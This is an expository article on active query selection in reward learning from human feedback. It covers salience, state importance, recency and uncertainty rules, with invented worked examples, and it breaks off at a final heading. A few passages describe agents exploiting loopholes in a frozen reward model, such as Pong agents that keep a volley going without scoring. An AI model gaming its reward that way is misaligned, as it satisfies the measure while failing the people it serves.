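# Choosing which events to ask a person about in reward learning

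## Learning a goal from a small number of questions

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from people's judgments of its behaviour, instead of pursuing a formula that a programmer wrote in advance. People have time to judge only a tiny share of what the system does, so the moments they judge must be chosen. This makes reward learning a case of active learning, the study of learners that pick which examples a person should label. The problem comes up in robotics, game playing and the training of language models. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human feedback played a decisive part in turning language models towards human objectives.

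### Agents, rewards and the cost of judgment

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program is the *agent*. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*, which rates what just happened. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions: a mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. One attempt at the task is an *episode*, and the sequence of states and actions in that attempt is a *trajectory*. A *segment*, or clip, is a short continuous stretch of a trajectory. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its *return*:

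$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be computed from its sensor readings, and a simple reward that only approximates the real aim often leads to behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what people want.

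Having a person rate each action rarely works, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, because it takes too much effort, the agent would have to stop and wait for every rating, and people struggle to give consistent numbers to single actions.

In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each agent trained for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. A person watching eight hours a day would need almost four months to see it all. The experimenters instead asked for 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps, which took about five hours. The clips covered at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.5% of the agent's training.

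A small number of answers can be enough because they train a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how good a person would judge a state, an action or a stretch of behaviour to be. The reward model then rates the steps that nobody looked at. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating the "What?" from the "How?", because the agent learns what to achieve from the person's answers and how to achieve it through ordinary reinforcement learning. In simulated robotics, Christiano and colleagues' agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well on all eight tasks as agents that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

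### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains an early statement of the problem. The paper sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including *scalable oversight*, which is the problem of training a system safely when its true objective is impractical to check often. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's true objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody will spend that long on every training episode.

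Their framework for this is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. It is like ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of the steps or episodes, even though its performance counts on all of them. It therefore has to infer the other rewards from the few it sees. Amodei and colleagues drew heavily on an informal essay by one of their co-authors, and Kaufmann and colleagues credit the concept to Paul Christiano.

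The framework has a random and an active version. In the random version, the agent sees a random subset of the rewards. Amodei and colleagues suggest first testing this on a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, by showing the agent the reward on a random 10% of episodes and checking whether it learns nearly as quickly as it would if it saw every reward. The baseline to beat is an agent that discards the other 90% of episodes, which would need about ten times as many episodes to observe the same number of rewards as an agent that sees them all.

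In the active version, the agent can request the reward for whichever episodes or steps would teach it most. It should keep both the number of requests and the total training time low, and some researchers explicitly penalize the agent for each reward it observes. Amodei and colleagues considered this the more interesting version and suggested, among other things, that the agent could learn to identify "salient" events in its environment and request the rewards for those.

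Their example is Space Invaders, an Atari game in which the player shoots at descending ships. With the score hidden, the agent might ask how many points it got on the frame where an enemy ship blew up, and then how many it got for a bigger ship. A handful of questions like these might reveal the whole reward structure.

To see why this is attractive, suppose that points arrive on one frame in 200. An agent that asks about 100 random frames has about a 61% chance of hearing "zero" every time. If it asked about explosions instead, it could learn the value of each type of ship within a few questions.

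However, Amodei and colleagues did not define salience, and they ran no experiment. An explosion looks important to someone who already knows that shooting games reward explosions, but the agent has not yet learned what earns reward. It would have to recognise important events by some other sign, such as a sudden change on the screen, and whether that sign corresponds to reward will depend on the task.

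Kaufmann and colleagues find that the term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" is less common in recent work, and they treat the idea as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017) use the same term for a different problem, which doesn't involve choosing questions. In their paper, *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a robot has a reward function in some environments and must carry its skills over to others where it has none.

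### Rating an event and comparing two clips

A *query* is one question the learner asks a person, and the *query budget* is the number of queries it may ask. The 2016 proposal assumes that the learner asks how good a single event was. The person answers with a number, or with "right" or "wrong". In the other common type of query, the learner shows the person two segments and asks which is better.

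Questions about single events remain in use. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), the agent finishes an episode, picks out the actions it is least sure about, and asks several trainers whether each was right. In the experiments, programs of varying reliability simulated the trainers. Unlike in most reward learning, the agent already has a reward from its environment and uses the answers to adjust its policy directly, without a reward model.

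An answer about one step is easy to learn from because it is clear which step earned it, but it is harder to give. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a rating in isolation has no reference point, so the person has to keep a consistent scale in mind from one question to the next. In some tasks, such as controlling simulated robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours, people can hardly tell whether one movement was good but can judge where a sequence of movements led, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*.

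Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people compared clips far more consistently than they scored them. They also tested how this choice affected learning, using a *simulated teacher*, a program that answers queries from a known reward function in place of a person. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from scores, but on the Atari games neither was consistently ahead. The evidence that people answer comparisons more consistently is therefore stronger than the evidence that comparisons are better for training the reward model.

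Clip length also matters. On the robot tasks, getting the same results with single frames instead of clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The experimenters settled on clips of one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average query.

The experimenters told those contractors that a clip of the agent shooting an enemy ship is better than a clip of an enemy ship shooting the agent. Contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the experimenters discarded the "can't tell" answers. In games where points are scarce, quite often neither clip contains any reward, and the simulated teacher then reports a tie. A tie still gives some information, but a limited set of questions would teach little if most of the answers were ties, so finding the eventful moments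 matters for comparisons as it does for ratings.

### From answers to a reward model

A rating can train a reward model directly: adjust the model until its prediction is close to the number the person gave. A comparison contains no number, so the learner needs an assumption that links rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Write $S_A$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A, and $S_B$ for the same sum over clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

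$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{S_B - S_A}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2.0 and clip B a total of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82, that the person will choose A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, which is 0.20 if they pick A and 1.70 if they pick B. If they pick B, the next update moves the two totals closer together, and if such answers continue, later updates push B's total above A's.

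The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Asking a person to compare clips of equal length therefore can't determine the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues normalize the predicted rewards to an average of zero.

The formula also uses each clip's total reward. If a person prefers clip A because of one explosion at step 14, their answer applies to the whole clip. To learn that the explosion was responsible, the reward model needs other comparisons in which explosions occur without the rest of clip A, whereas asking the person to rate the explosion itself would have taken one question.

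People also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the two clips are. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 0.82 above to about 0.79 and caps the predicted probability at 95%, even when one clip is much better than the other.

### The training loop

A learner does not collect all its answers first and train afterwards. It goes round a loop:

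1. The agent acts in its environment under the current policy, and the learner stores the trajectories.
2. The learner selects segments from those trajectories and forms queries.
3. A person, or a simulated teacher, answers them.
4. The learner refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.
5. The agent trains on the rewards that the refitted model predicts, and acts again.

In the system of Christiano and colleagues, these steps run at the same time, so the agent need not wait for the person. On Atari, the learner starts by asking 500 questions about the behavior of an untrained policy, then asks at a falling rate. The rate drops to half its initial value after 5 million frames and about a third after 10 million. The early answers give the agent a sensible goal to start with, and later ones keep the reward model up to date as the agent reaches new situations.

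The later answers are indispensable. When Christiano and colleagues gathered every comparison at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent behaved oddly in pursuing that part. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Leike and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent will find the loopholes in a reward model that has stopped learning, and that people can close them only by judging what the agent is doing now. Answers about *on-policy* behaviour, meaning behaviour that the current version of the agent produces, are therefore worth more than one would expect from their number.

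Leike and colleagues also want the agent to share responsibility for deciding when it needs feedback. Otherwise the person would have to watch for those moments, which would undo most of the saving.

### Where the choosing happens

In ordinary active learning, the learner chooses examples from an existing set, such as a collection of photographs, for a person to label. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that a reinforcement learner also influences which data exist. Selection takes place at three points in the loop.

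The events a person can be asked about depend on what the agent does. An agent that always acts safely produces no recordings of risky behaviour for a person to judge. Most systems ask about whatever trajectories training happens to produce. An agent could also seek out states in order to ask about them, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that states that are informative about the reward may be bad ones to spend time in. One way to avoid this problem is to ask about imagined behaviour, which the agent generates with a learned model of its environment. Leike and colleagues suggest that the agent could then learn that an outcome is unacceptable before it occurs, but they warn that such a model may leave out important details or produce videos that people cannot understand.

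The next step in selection is to draw a *candidate pool*, the set of possible questions from which the learner picks the ones it asks. The pool can hold only a small fraction of all possible questions. Fifty million steps contain two million separate clips of 25 steps, which make about two trillion pairs. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they would ask about, which for 5,500 questions is about 55,000 pairs, or 110,000 clips. An event that appears in one clip in a million would have only about a 10% chance of getting into a pool of that size. Ranking the candidates can't recover an event that the pool lacks. Reports of new selection rules tend to focus on the ranking, although a random draw has usually excluded nearly all possible questions before the ranking starts.

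The learner then decides what to ask. It ranks the candidates by an *acquisition function*, which scores how useful each answer would be, and sends the top candidates to the person. Most published rules differ at this step, and Zhang and colleagues identify query selection as an important component of learning from preferences.

### Five rules and three disputes

Researchers have proposed many acquisition functions, and most are variants or mixtures of five ideas:

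- Ask about events that stand out, as Amodei and colleagues suggested, because rewards tend to cluster around them.
- Ask where the reward model is unsure, as Christiano and colleagues did by looking for pairs on which several reward models disagreed.
- Ask questions that differ from one another, so that a batch of queries does not buy the same answer several times.
- Ask what would change the agent's choice, and leave alone any uncertainty that makes no difference to how it acts.
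- Ask at random, which costs nothing to compute and cannot go wrong because of a mistaken idea of what is informative.

Random choice is on the list because it is a serious competitor. Kaufmann and colleagues found that rules based on uncertainty often did better than random selection in published comparisons, but that random selection was competitive in some of them. They did not settle which rule suits which situation. The most basic dispute is therefore whether choosing questions deliberately works better than choosing them at random, and by enough to justify the extra effort.

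Another dispute concerns the person answering. A question can be informative in theory but nearly impossible to answer in practice, for instance when two clips are so alike that the person can only guess. Tests with a simulated teacher that always picks the clip with the higher total reward will not reveal this problem. The remaining dispute is about rare events. A robot may injure someone once in a million steps, and it is unclear whether any method of choosing a few thousand questions would ever show that step to a person.

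## Asking about events that stand out

Before anyone has answered a question, a reward model's predictions reflect only its random starting weights, and so does any estimate of where those predictions are uncertain. Rules that look for striking events, such as a cup smashing on the floor, can still choose sensible questions at this stage, which is the strongest argument for using them.

They also take little compute. Scoring a moment can take as little as one subtraction, whereas the usual estimate of uncertainty requires several reward models. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained only one in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, because training several can take too much compute when the reward model is as large as a language model.

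The questions also make sense to people. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) showed people short clips of programs playing Pac-Man and asked which program they would choose to play on their behalf. When a rule had picked the clips for their importance, participants typically gave concrete reasons for their choice, such as that one program ate ghosts and so earned more points. When the clips came from the start of the game, participants mostly gave general impressions.

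### Change, surprise and novelty

Salient events had a place in reinforcement learning well before the 2016 proposal to ask about them. In 2004, Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put an agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. They told the agent in advance what counted as salient: any change in the intensity of light or sound. They meant these signs to be independent of any particular task. Whenever a salient event $e$ occurred, the agent received a bonus:

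$$r^{i}_{t+1} = \tau\,\bigl[1 - P_e(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)\bigr]$$

Here $P_e$ is the probability the agent's learned model of the event assigned to what happened, and $\tau$ is a constant. If the model assigned a probability of 0.1 to the light coming on, the bonus was $0.9\tau$. Once practice had raised the probability to 0.95, the bonus fell to $0.05\tau$ and the agent moved on to something else. It learned to work the light switch early and eventually learned to make the monkey cry out, which took 14 actions in sequence.

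This agent used surprise to decide what to practise, without asking anyone questions. A learner could use the same score to choose questions, by asking about the salient events that its model predicted worst. This would save questions, because the learner would stop asking about the light switch once it could predict what the switch did. However, it would also stop asking about other predictable events, even if they mattered to the person.

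Novelty is a related score that needs no predictions. It measures how far a state lies from the nearest state the agent has visited before:

$$d(s) = \min_{s' \in \text{visited}} \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

The states are lists of numbers, such as the distances from Pac-Man to the nearest ghost and the nearest food. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested a learner that asked for help whenever $d(s)$ exceeded its average value. Novelty and surprise don't always occur together. An empty room that the robot has never entered is novel, even if everything in it behaves as expected, while a cup that falls in a familiar room is surprising.

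### Moments where the choice of action matters

Some moments matter even though nothing visible happens. In an example from Amir and Amir, a car approaches the motorway exit it needs. The road looks the same as it did a second earlier, but missing the exit would cause a long delay.

Rules based on *state importance* find such moments with *Q-values*. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

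$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If every action leads to much the same result, the gap is close to zero. Many agents already compute Q-values to choose their actions, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

Other papers measure the gap differently. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the best Q-value exceeds the average by more than a threshold. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses the gap between the best and second-best actions. Suppose four actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and −50. The best-to-worst gap is 60, the best-to-average gap is about 15, and the best-to-second-best gap is 0.1. One disastrous action is enough to make the best-to-worst gap large, but the best-to-second-best gap is large only when one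 action is much better than all the others.

The best-to-worst version works poorly when there are many actions, because a driver can nearly always steer into the barrier and so the gap is large in almost every state. Amir and Amir acknowledge that this version may not make sense in such settings, because an agent would never consider the worst action. The best-to-average version has the opposite problem, because one very bad action among many barely changes the average. If 199 steering angles are worth 10 and one is worth −50, the gap is only 0.3.

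In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) used the best-to-worst gap to decide when one program should advise another. The teacher had mastered Pac-Man and could give the student up to 1,000 pieces of advice, each saying which move to make next. One well-played game takes about twice that many steps. Saving the advice for important states worked slightly but consistently better than giving it all at the beginning. It worked better still when the teacher gave advice only in important states where the student was about to make a mistake.

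The experimenters tried ten importance thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best one, which makes the rule look better than it is. In Pac-Man the best threshold ranged from 20 to 250. Someone who can ask only a few hundred questions can't tune a threshold this way.

Torrey and Taylor took the formula from earlier work by Jeffery Clouse. Clouse computed the gap from the learner's own half-trained Q-values and treated a small gap as a sign that the learner did not know what to do. The gap can therefore be used in opposite ways, either to ask when it is large because the moment is important, or to ask when it is small because the learner is unsure.

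Amir and colleagues compared the two in Pac-Man. A student program requested attention from a simulated teacher, which then decided whether to use one of its limited pieces of advice. Students that made requests when the gap was large learned about as well as students whose teacher watched constantly, and they needed attention in 64,711 states instead of 72,382. Students that made requests when the gap was small, or when the state was unfamiliar, did worse than students that made requests at random.

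But this teacher gave advice only in states where its own Q-values had a large gap, so the test favoured students that looked for large gaps. When the students alone chose which states to get advice in, the experimenters found no significant differences between the three rules. They expect importance to work poorly where mistakes are easy to undo, as when a robot maps new territory, and think unfamiliarity and uncertainty would be more useful there.

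Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS method uses the gap to choose which clips to show people. Participants compared two of three Pac-Man programs, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, and earned ten cents each time they picked the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. In the second, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high as with random clips.

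Huang and colleagues found something similar with 60 people and two driving programs. The programs crashed about equally often, but one failed in simple traffic situations that the other handled. People were significantly more likely to take control from the worse program if they had seen ten critical states from each, but not if they had seen random states or a minute of driving.

There is therefore decent evidence that people learn more about an agent from important moments than from random ones. It is less clear that a reward model would learn more from people's answers about those moments. The participants judged whole agents that had finished training, and the students in the Pac-Man experiments received advice about actions. A direct test would train one reward model on answers about detected events and another on the same number of answers about random moments, but none of these experiments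 did this. *From Actions to Words* (2025) also uses HIGHLIGHTS summaries of an agent as the baseline in a user study.

State importance is also harder to use in reward learning, because Q-values depend on a reward. Torrey and Taylor's teacher had learned from the real score. An agent without a score has to compute its Q-values from the current reward model, so they are meaningless until the person has answered some questions. After that, state importance is high only where the reward model already predicts that the choice of action matters. State importance therefore lacks the main advantage of change and surprise, which don't depend on the reward model. Amir and Amir warn that weak agents may fail to recognise states that people would find important, and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents.

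### High predicted reward and recent behaviour

Once the reward model has some training, the learner can ask about the clips that the model rates most highly. These questions are likely to expose mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 clips are all worth zero and that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 3.2, even though that clip is worth zero. Such overestimates do the most damage because the agent trains to produce whatever the reward model rates highly.

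A comparison only shows how two clips differ, so it will not reveal the mistake if the reward model overrates both equally. The learner would do better to compare the clip the model rates highest with an ordinary one, or to ask for a rating.

This rule can't correct the opposite mistake. If the reward model underrates a good way of doing the task, the agent will avoid it, so it will never appear among the top clips. The rule also doesn't help when the person makes the same mistake as the reward model, which can happen when a language model's wrong solution looks convincing.

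Another approach is to ask only about the agent's recent behaviour. Many learners store past behaviour in a *replay buffer* and draw their questions from all of it. Hu and colleagues studied this using an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. Whether they chose clips at random or by the disagreement between reward models, the clips mostly showed places the current agent no longer went. The answers improved the reward model in general but did little to improve the agent. Hu and colleagues call this *query-policy misalignment*.

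Their remedy is to pick clips at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. They tested it on six simulated locomotion tasks and three tasks with a robot arm, using a simulated teacher. On all six locomotion tasks, their method clearly beat two earlier methods that chose questions by disagreement. Drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer made the results worse.

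Besides changing the choice of questions, the method trained the agent more heavily on recent experience and cut each judged clip into shorter pieces to get more training data. When Hu and colleagues tested the parts separately, asking about recent behaviour helped by itself, but the method succeeded because it combined this with training on recent experience. Learners that train only on fresh behaviour already ask about it, so they would gain nothing from the change.

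A learner can combine recency with the other rules by searching only the latest trajectories for salient events, since recency alone doesn't determine which moments to ask about.

### Building an event detector

The same steps turn any score into questions. The numbers below come from Amir and Amir's Pac-Man experiments, except in the last step, which adapts the method to reward learning.

1. **Score each moment.** HIGHLIGHTS computes the importance of every state as the agent plays 50 simulated games.
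2. **Apply a threshold.** It keeps the five best moments found so far, so a new one must beat the lowest score among them.
3. **Drop near-duplicates in time.** After accepting a moment, it ignores the next 50 states. Otherwise one chase by a ghost could supply all five clips.
4. **Cut a clip.** Each clip contains 40 states: 29 before the chosen moment, the moment itself and 10 after it. A single frame would mean little to the viewer.
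5. **Ask.** The learner asks the person to rate the event, or to compare its clip with another one.

HIGHLIGHTS selects moments as the games are played, which saves memory but can cause it to miss the most important one. Suppose importance climbs from 100 to 300 over 30 steps as a ghost closes in, and the lowest score in the current selection is 120. HIGHLIGHTS accepts a moment within the first four steps and ends its clip ten steps later. It misses the peak, which falls within the 50 states it skips. With a complete recording, it could avoid this by selecting the highest-scoring moment first and then discarding that moment's neighbours.

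Clips from different games can also be nearly identical. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new moment with the most similar one already selected and keeps whichever is more important. Huang and colleagues instead collected 10,000 steps of driving, took the most critical 10%, sorted them into ten groups of similar states, and showed the most critical state from each group.

### Ten steps of an office robot

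The invented example below shows which events three of these rules would pick. A robot is cleaning an office, and its reward model has learned from a few answers that visible dirt is bad. Surprise is one minus the probability that the robot's model gave to what happened. Importance is the highest Q-value minus the lowest. The last column shows what the person would say if asked.

| Step | What happens | Surprise | Importance | Predicted reward | Person's rating |
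|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives along the corridor | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Somebody turns on a radio | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 3 | The radio changes station | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wipes crumbs off a desk | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1 |
| 5 | Puts a signed contract in the recycling | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −50 |
| 6 | Drives round a chair | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 7 | Reaches the top of the stairs | 0.10 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
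| 8 | Turns away from the stairs | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 9 | Knocks over a cup | 0.80 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −5 |
| 10 | Sweeps the pieces under a rug | 0.30 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −2 |

Each rule can select two steps to ask about. It picks the highest-scoring step first and excludes the steps directly before and after each chosen step.

With a threshold of 0.5, the surprise rule selects steps 2, 3 and 9. It then drops step 3 as a near-duplicate of step 2, leaving one question about the radio and one about the cup. The radio question is wasted, but the answer about the cup shows that breaking things is worse than the reward model predicted.

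With a threshold of 2.5, the importance rule finds steps 7, 8 and 9. It drops step 8, so the learner asks about the stairs and the cup. The stairs are dangerous, but the robot didn't fall, so the person rates that event zero. To learn how bad a fall would be, the learner would have to ask about a hypothetical one.

With a threshold of 0.8, the predicted-reward rule selects the rug and the crumbs for questions. The question about the rug is the most useful of the six for correcting what the robot does next, because the reward model's highest rating went to something the person dislikes.

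All three rules miss step 5, when the robot recycles the contract, though this harms the person far more than everything else put together. The robot recycles paper all day, so the step is unsurprising. The reward model scores the contract as litter, so the Q-values hardly differ and the predicted reward is only moderate. Restricting the questions to recent behaviour wouldn't help either, because all ten steps are recent.

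Two random questions would have had a 20% chance of including step 5. If the same ten steps kept recurring with the same scores, random questions would take five runs on average to find the contract, while the detectors would never find it. In a stream of 1,000 steps, two random questions per run would take 500 runs on average. Random questions are slow, but they give every step some chance of being asked about, so a detector could reserve part of its query budget for them.

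### Irrelevant events, noise and delayed effects

What stands out to the learner may not matter to the person, and the contract is one example of this general problem. In the playroom of Singh and colleagues, light and sound were salient because the designers defined them that way. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises a related concern about HIGHLIGHTS. It argues that large gaps in value pick out the agent's best performance, but people also need to see its limitations.

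People are unlikely to notice what a detector leaves out. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people selections of critical states from the game Pong, some of them deliberately faulty. Participants said they trusted the program much less when a selection contained a wrong action, but their stated trust did not fall significantly when a selection omitted an important kind of moment. Someone who answers a learner's questions about cups and stairs may likewise assume that the learner has asked about everything important.

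Event detection can tolerate false alarms, which use one question each. The person can say that the radio is irrelevant, and the learner can stop asking about radios. Several detectors can also share the budget. In the example, the three rules asked six questions and covered five different events. But neither the person's answers nor the extra detectors help with an event that every detector scores low.

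Random noise is a particular problem for rules based on surprise and novelty. Suppose a broken screen in the office shows one of 1,000 patterns at random each second. Even a perfect model gives each pattern a probability of 0.001, so the surprise stays at 0.999. The playroom agent moved on to new events because it got bored as events became predictable, but noise never becomes predictable. Each pattern may also differ from all the earlier ones, so novelty can stay high.

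One remedy is to score events by how quickly their prediction error is falling instead of how large it is. Practice reduces the error for a light switch but not for a broken screen. Noise also does less harm to a learner that is choosing questions than to one that is exploring. An explorer might watch the screen indefinitely, but a learner that has been told once "this is worth nothing" can discount similar moments if it recognises the similarity.

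Causes that come long before their effects are harder to deal with. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a small version of Pac-Man in which the agent has to eat food. The importance score was highest when Pac-Man was right next to the food, where one would not expect an agent to need guidance.

One likely reason is that the agent can correct an early wrong turn, so no single early step looks important, even if a long series of wrong turns ruins the game. Suppose that food is worth 10 and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. An agent next to the food can eat now for 10, or step away and come back for $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$, a gap of 1.9. When the agent is ten steps from the food, a step toward it is worth $10 \times 0.9^9 \approx 3.87$ and a step away is worth $10 \times 0.9^{11} \approx 3.14$, a gap of only 0.74.

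Change detectors are late in a different way, since they react when the cup breaks, not when the robot puts it too close to the edge. Showing more of what happened beforehand helps if the cause came a few seconds earlier, which is a good reason to put most of the clip before the chosen moment, as HIGHLIGHTS does. But if the robot recycles the contract on Monday and somebody looks for it on Friday, no clip of practical length will contain both events.

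## Asking where the reward model is unsure

A detector that looks for breakages keeps flagging them even after the reward model has learned that people dislike breakages. Rules based on uncertainty avoid these redundant questions by using the reward model's predictions. An answer the model can already predict teaches it almost nothing, so the learner asks the person to compare clips when the model is unsure which one they will prefer.

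Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each comparison pushes the difference between the two clips' total predicted rewards in proportion to the gap between the answer (1 for clip A, 0 for clip B) and the probability $p$ that the model gave to A. If the model's probabilities are right, the size of this gap averages $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when $p$ is 0.99. A question at $p = 0.5$ therefore moves the model about 25 times as much, on average, as one at $p = 0.99$.

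This calculation assumes the 0.99 is accurate. If the model is confident and wrong, it would learn a lot from a person's answer, but a rule based on uncertainty will not select that question.

### Noise and missing knowledge

The simplest score is the *entropy* of the predicted answer, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when $p$ is 0.9 and about 0.08 bits when $p$ is 0.99.

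A prediction that compares two clips can be close to 0.5 for two reasons. The reward model may have learned nothing about clips like these, so more answers will help. Or it may have learned plenty, but the clips are about equally good and people choose either one. Researchers call the uncertainty that more data removes *epistemic* and the noise that remains *aleatoric*. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019) gives the example of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. Labelling it does little to help a program tell other 1s from other 7s.

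Entropy does not separate the model's uncertainty about the reward from noise in the person's answers. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes demonstrations in which learners that maximised entropy kept asking about borderline cases and noisy regions. In reward learning, such a learner could use up its queries on questions the person might answer either way.

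*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, explains that the usual model, Bradley-Terry, assumes that each clip has one fixed reward and that only the person's choice is random. Any uncertainty about the reward is therefore epistemic, and an ideal score for choosing questions would measure how much of it an answer is expected to remove.

### Disagreement and mutual information

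To separate noise from missing knowledge, the learner can train several reward models on the same answers. Where the answers settle the matter, the models should agree, even if they all predict 0.5. Where the answers leave it open, the models can differ. Suppose there are $M$ models, model $i$ gives clip A a probability of $p_i$, and the average is $\bar p$. *Ensemble disagreement* is the spread of these predictions, usually their standard deviation:

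$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - \bar p)^2}$$

*Mutual information* is the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward from hearing the answer:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the noise that would remain on average if the correct model were known. Houlsby and colleagues named this score *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement*, or BALD, because it is high when the models make confident predictions that disagree.

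The table compares the three scores on four invented pairs of clips, each with predictions from three models.

| Pair | Predicted probability of A | Entropy of the average (bits) | Standard deviation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

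The first three pairs all have an entropy of 1 bit, so entropy can't be used to choose between them. All the models give pair 1 even odds, so an answer would not help the learner choose between the models. For pair 2, the models' own entropies are 0.29, 1 and 0.29 bits, which average 0.52. Subtracting this from 1 bit leaves 0.48 bits, the information an answer would provide on average about which model is right.

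Pairs 3 and 4 have the same standard deviation, but the mutual information is more than three times as high for pair 4. If the person picks clip B in pair 4, their answer is strong evidence for the third model, which gave B a probability of 0.21 while the others gave it 0.01. In pair 3, all three models give both answers fairly high probabilities, so neither answer is strong evidence for one model over the others. Rules that use standard deviation therefore undervalue questions where most models are nearly certain and one is less so.

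Noise in the answers also limits how much information a question can provide. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. A question on which two models completely disagree then yields $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$ bits. Picking out one reward function from 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, so it would take at least 14 comparisons on average, even if every question were ideal.

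To compute mutual information directly from its definition, the learner would have to refit the model for every possible answer to every candidate question and measure how much uncertainty about the weights remained. With 55,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, that means 110,000 refits. Houlsby and colleagues avoided this by using the symmetry of mutual information. The expected drop in uncertainty about the weights from learning the answer equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the answer from learning the weights. The learner can therefore fit the models once and compute the score from their predictions, as in the formula above.

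Finding the best set of questions is computationally intractable, so learners usually pick the best single question at each step. Clarke points out that a pair may be more useful than the disagreement on it suggests, because the answer can combine with earlier ones. Suppose the person has already preferred clip 1 to clip 2. If they now prefer clip 2 to clip 3, the learner can infer that they would prefer clip 1 to clip 3 without asking.

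### The rule that Christiano and colleagues used

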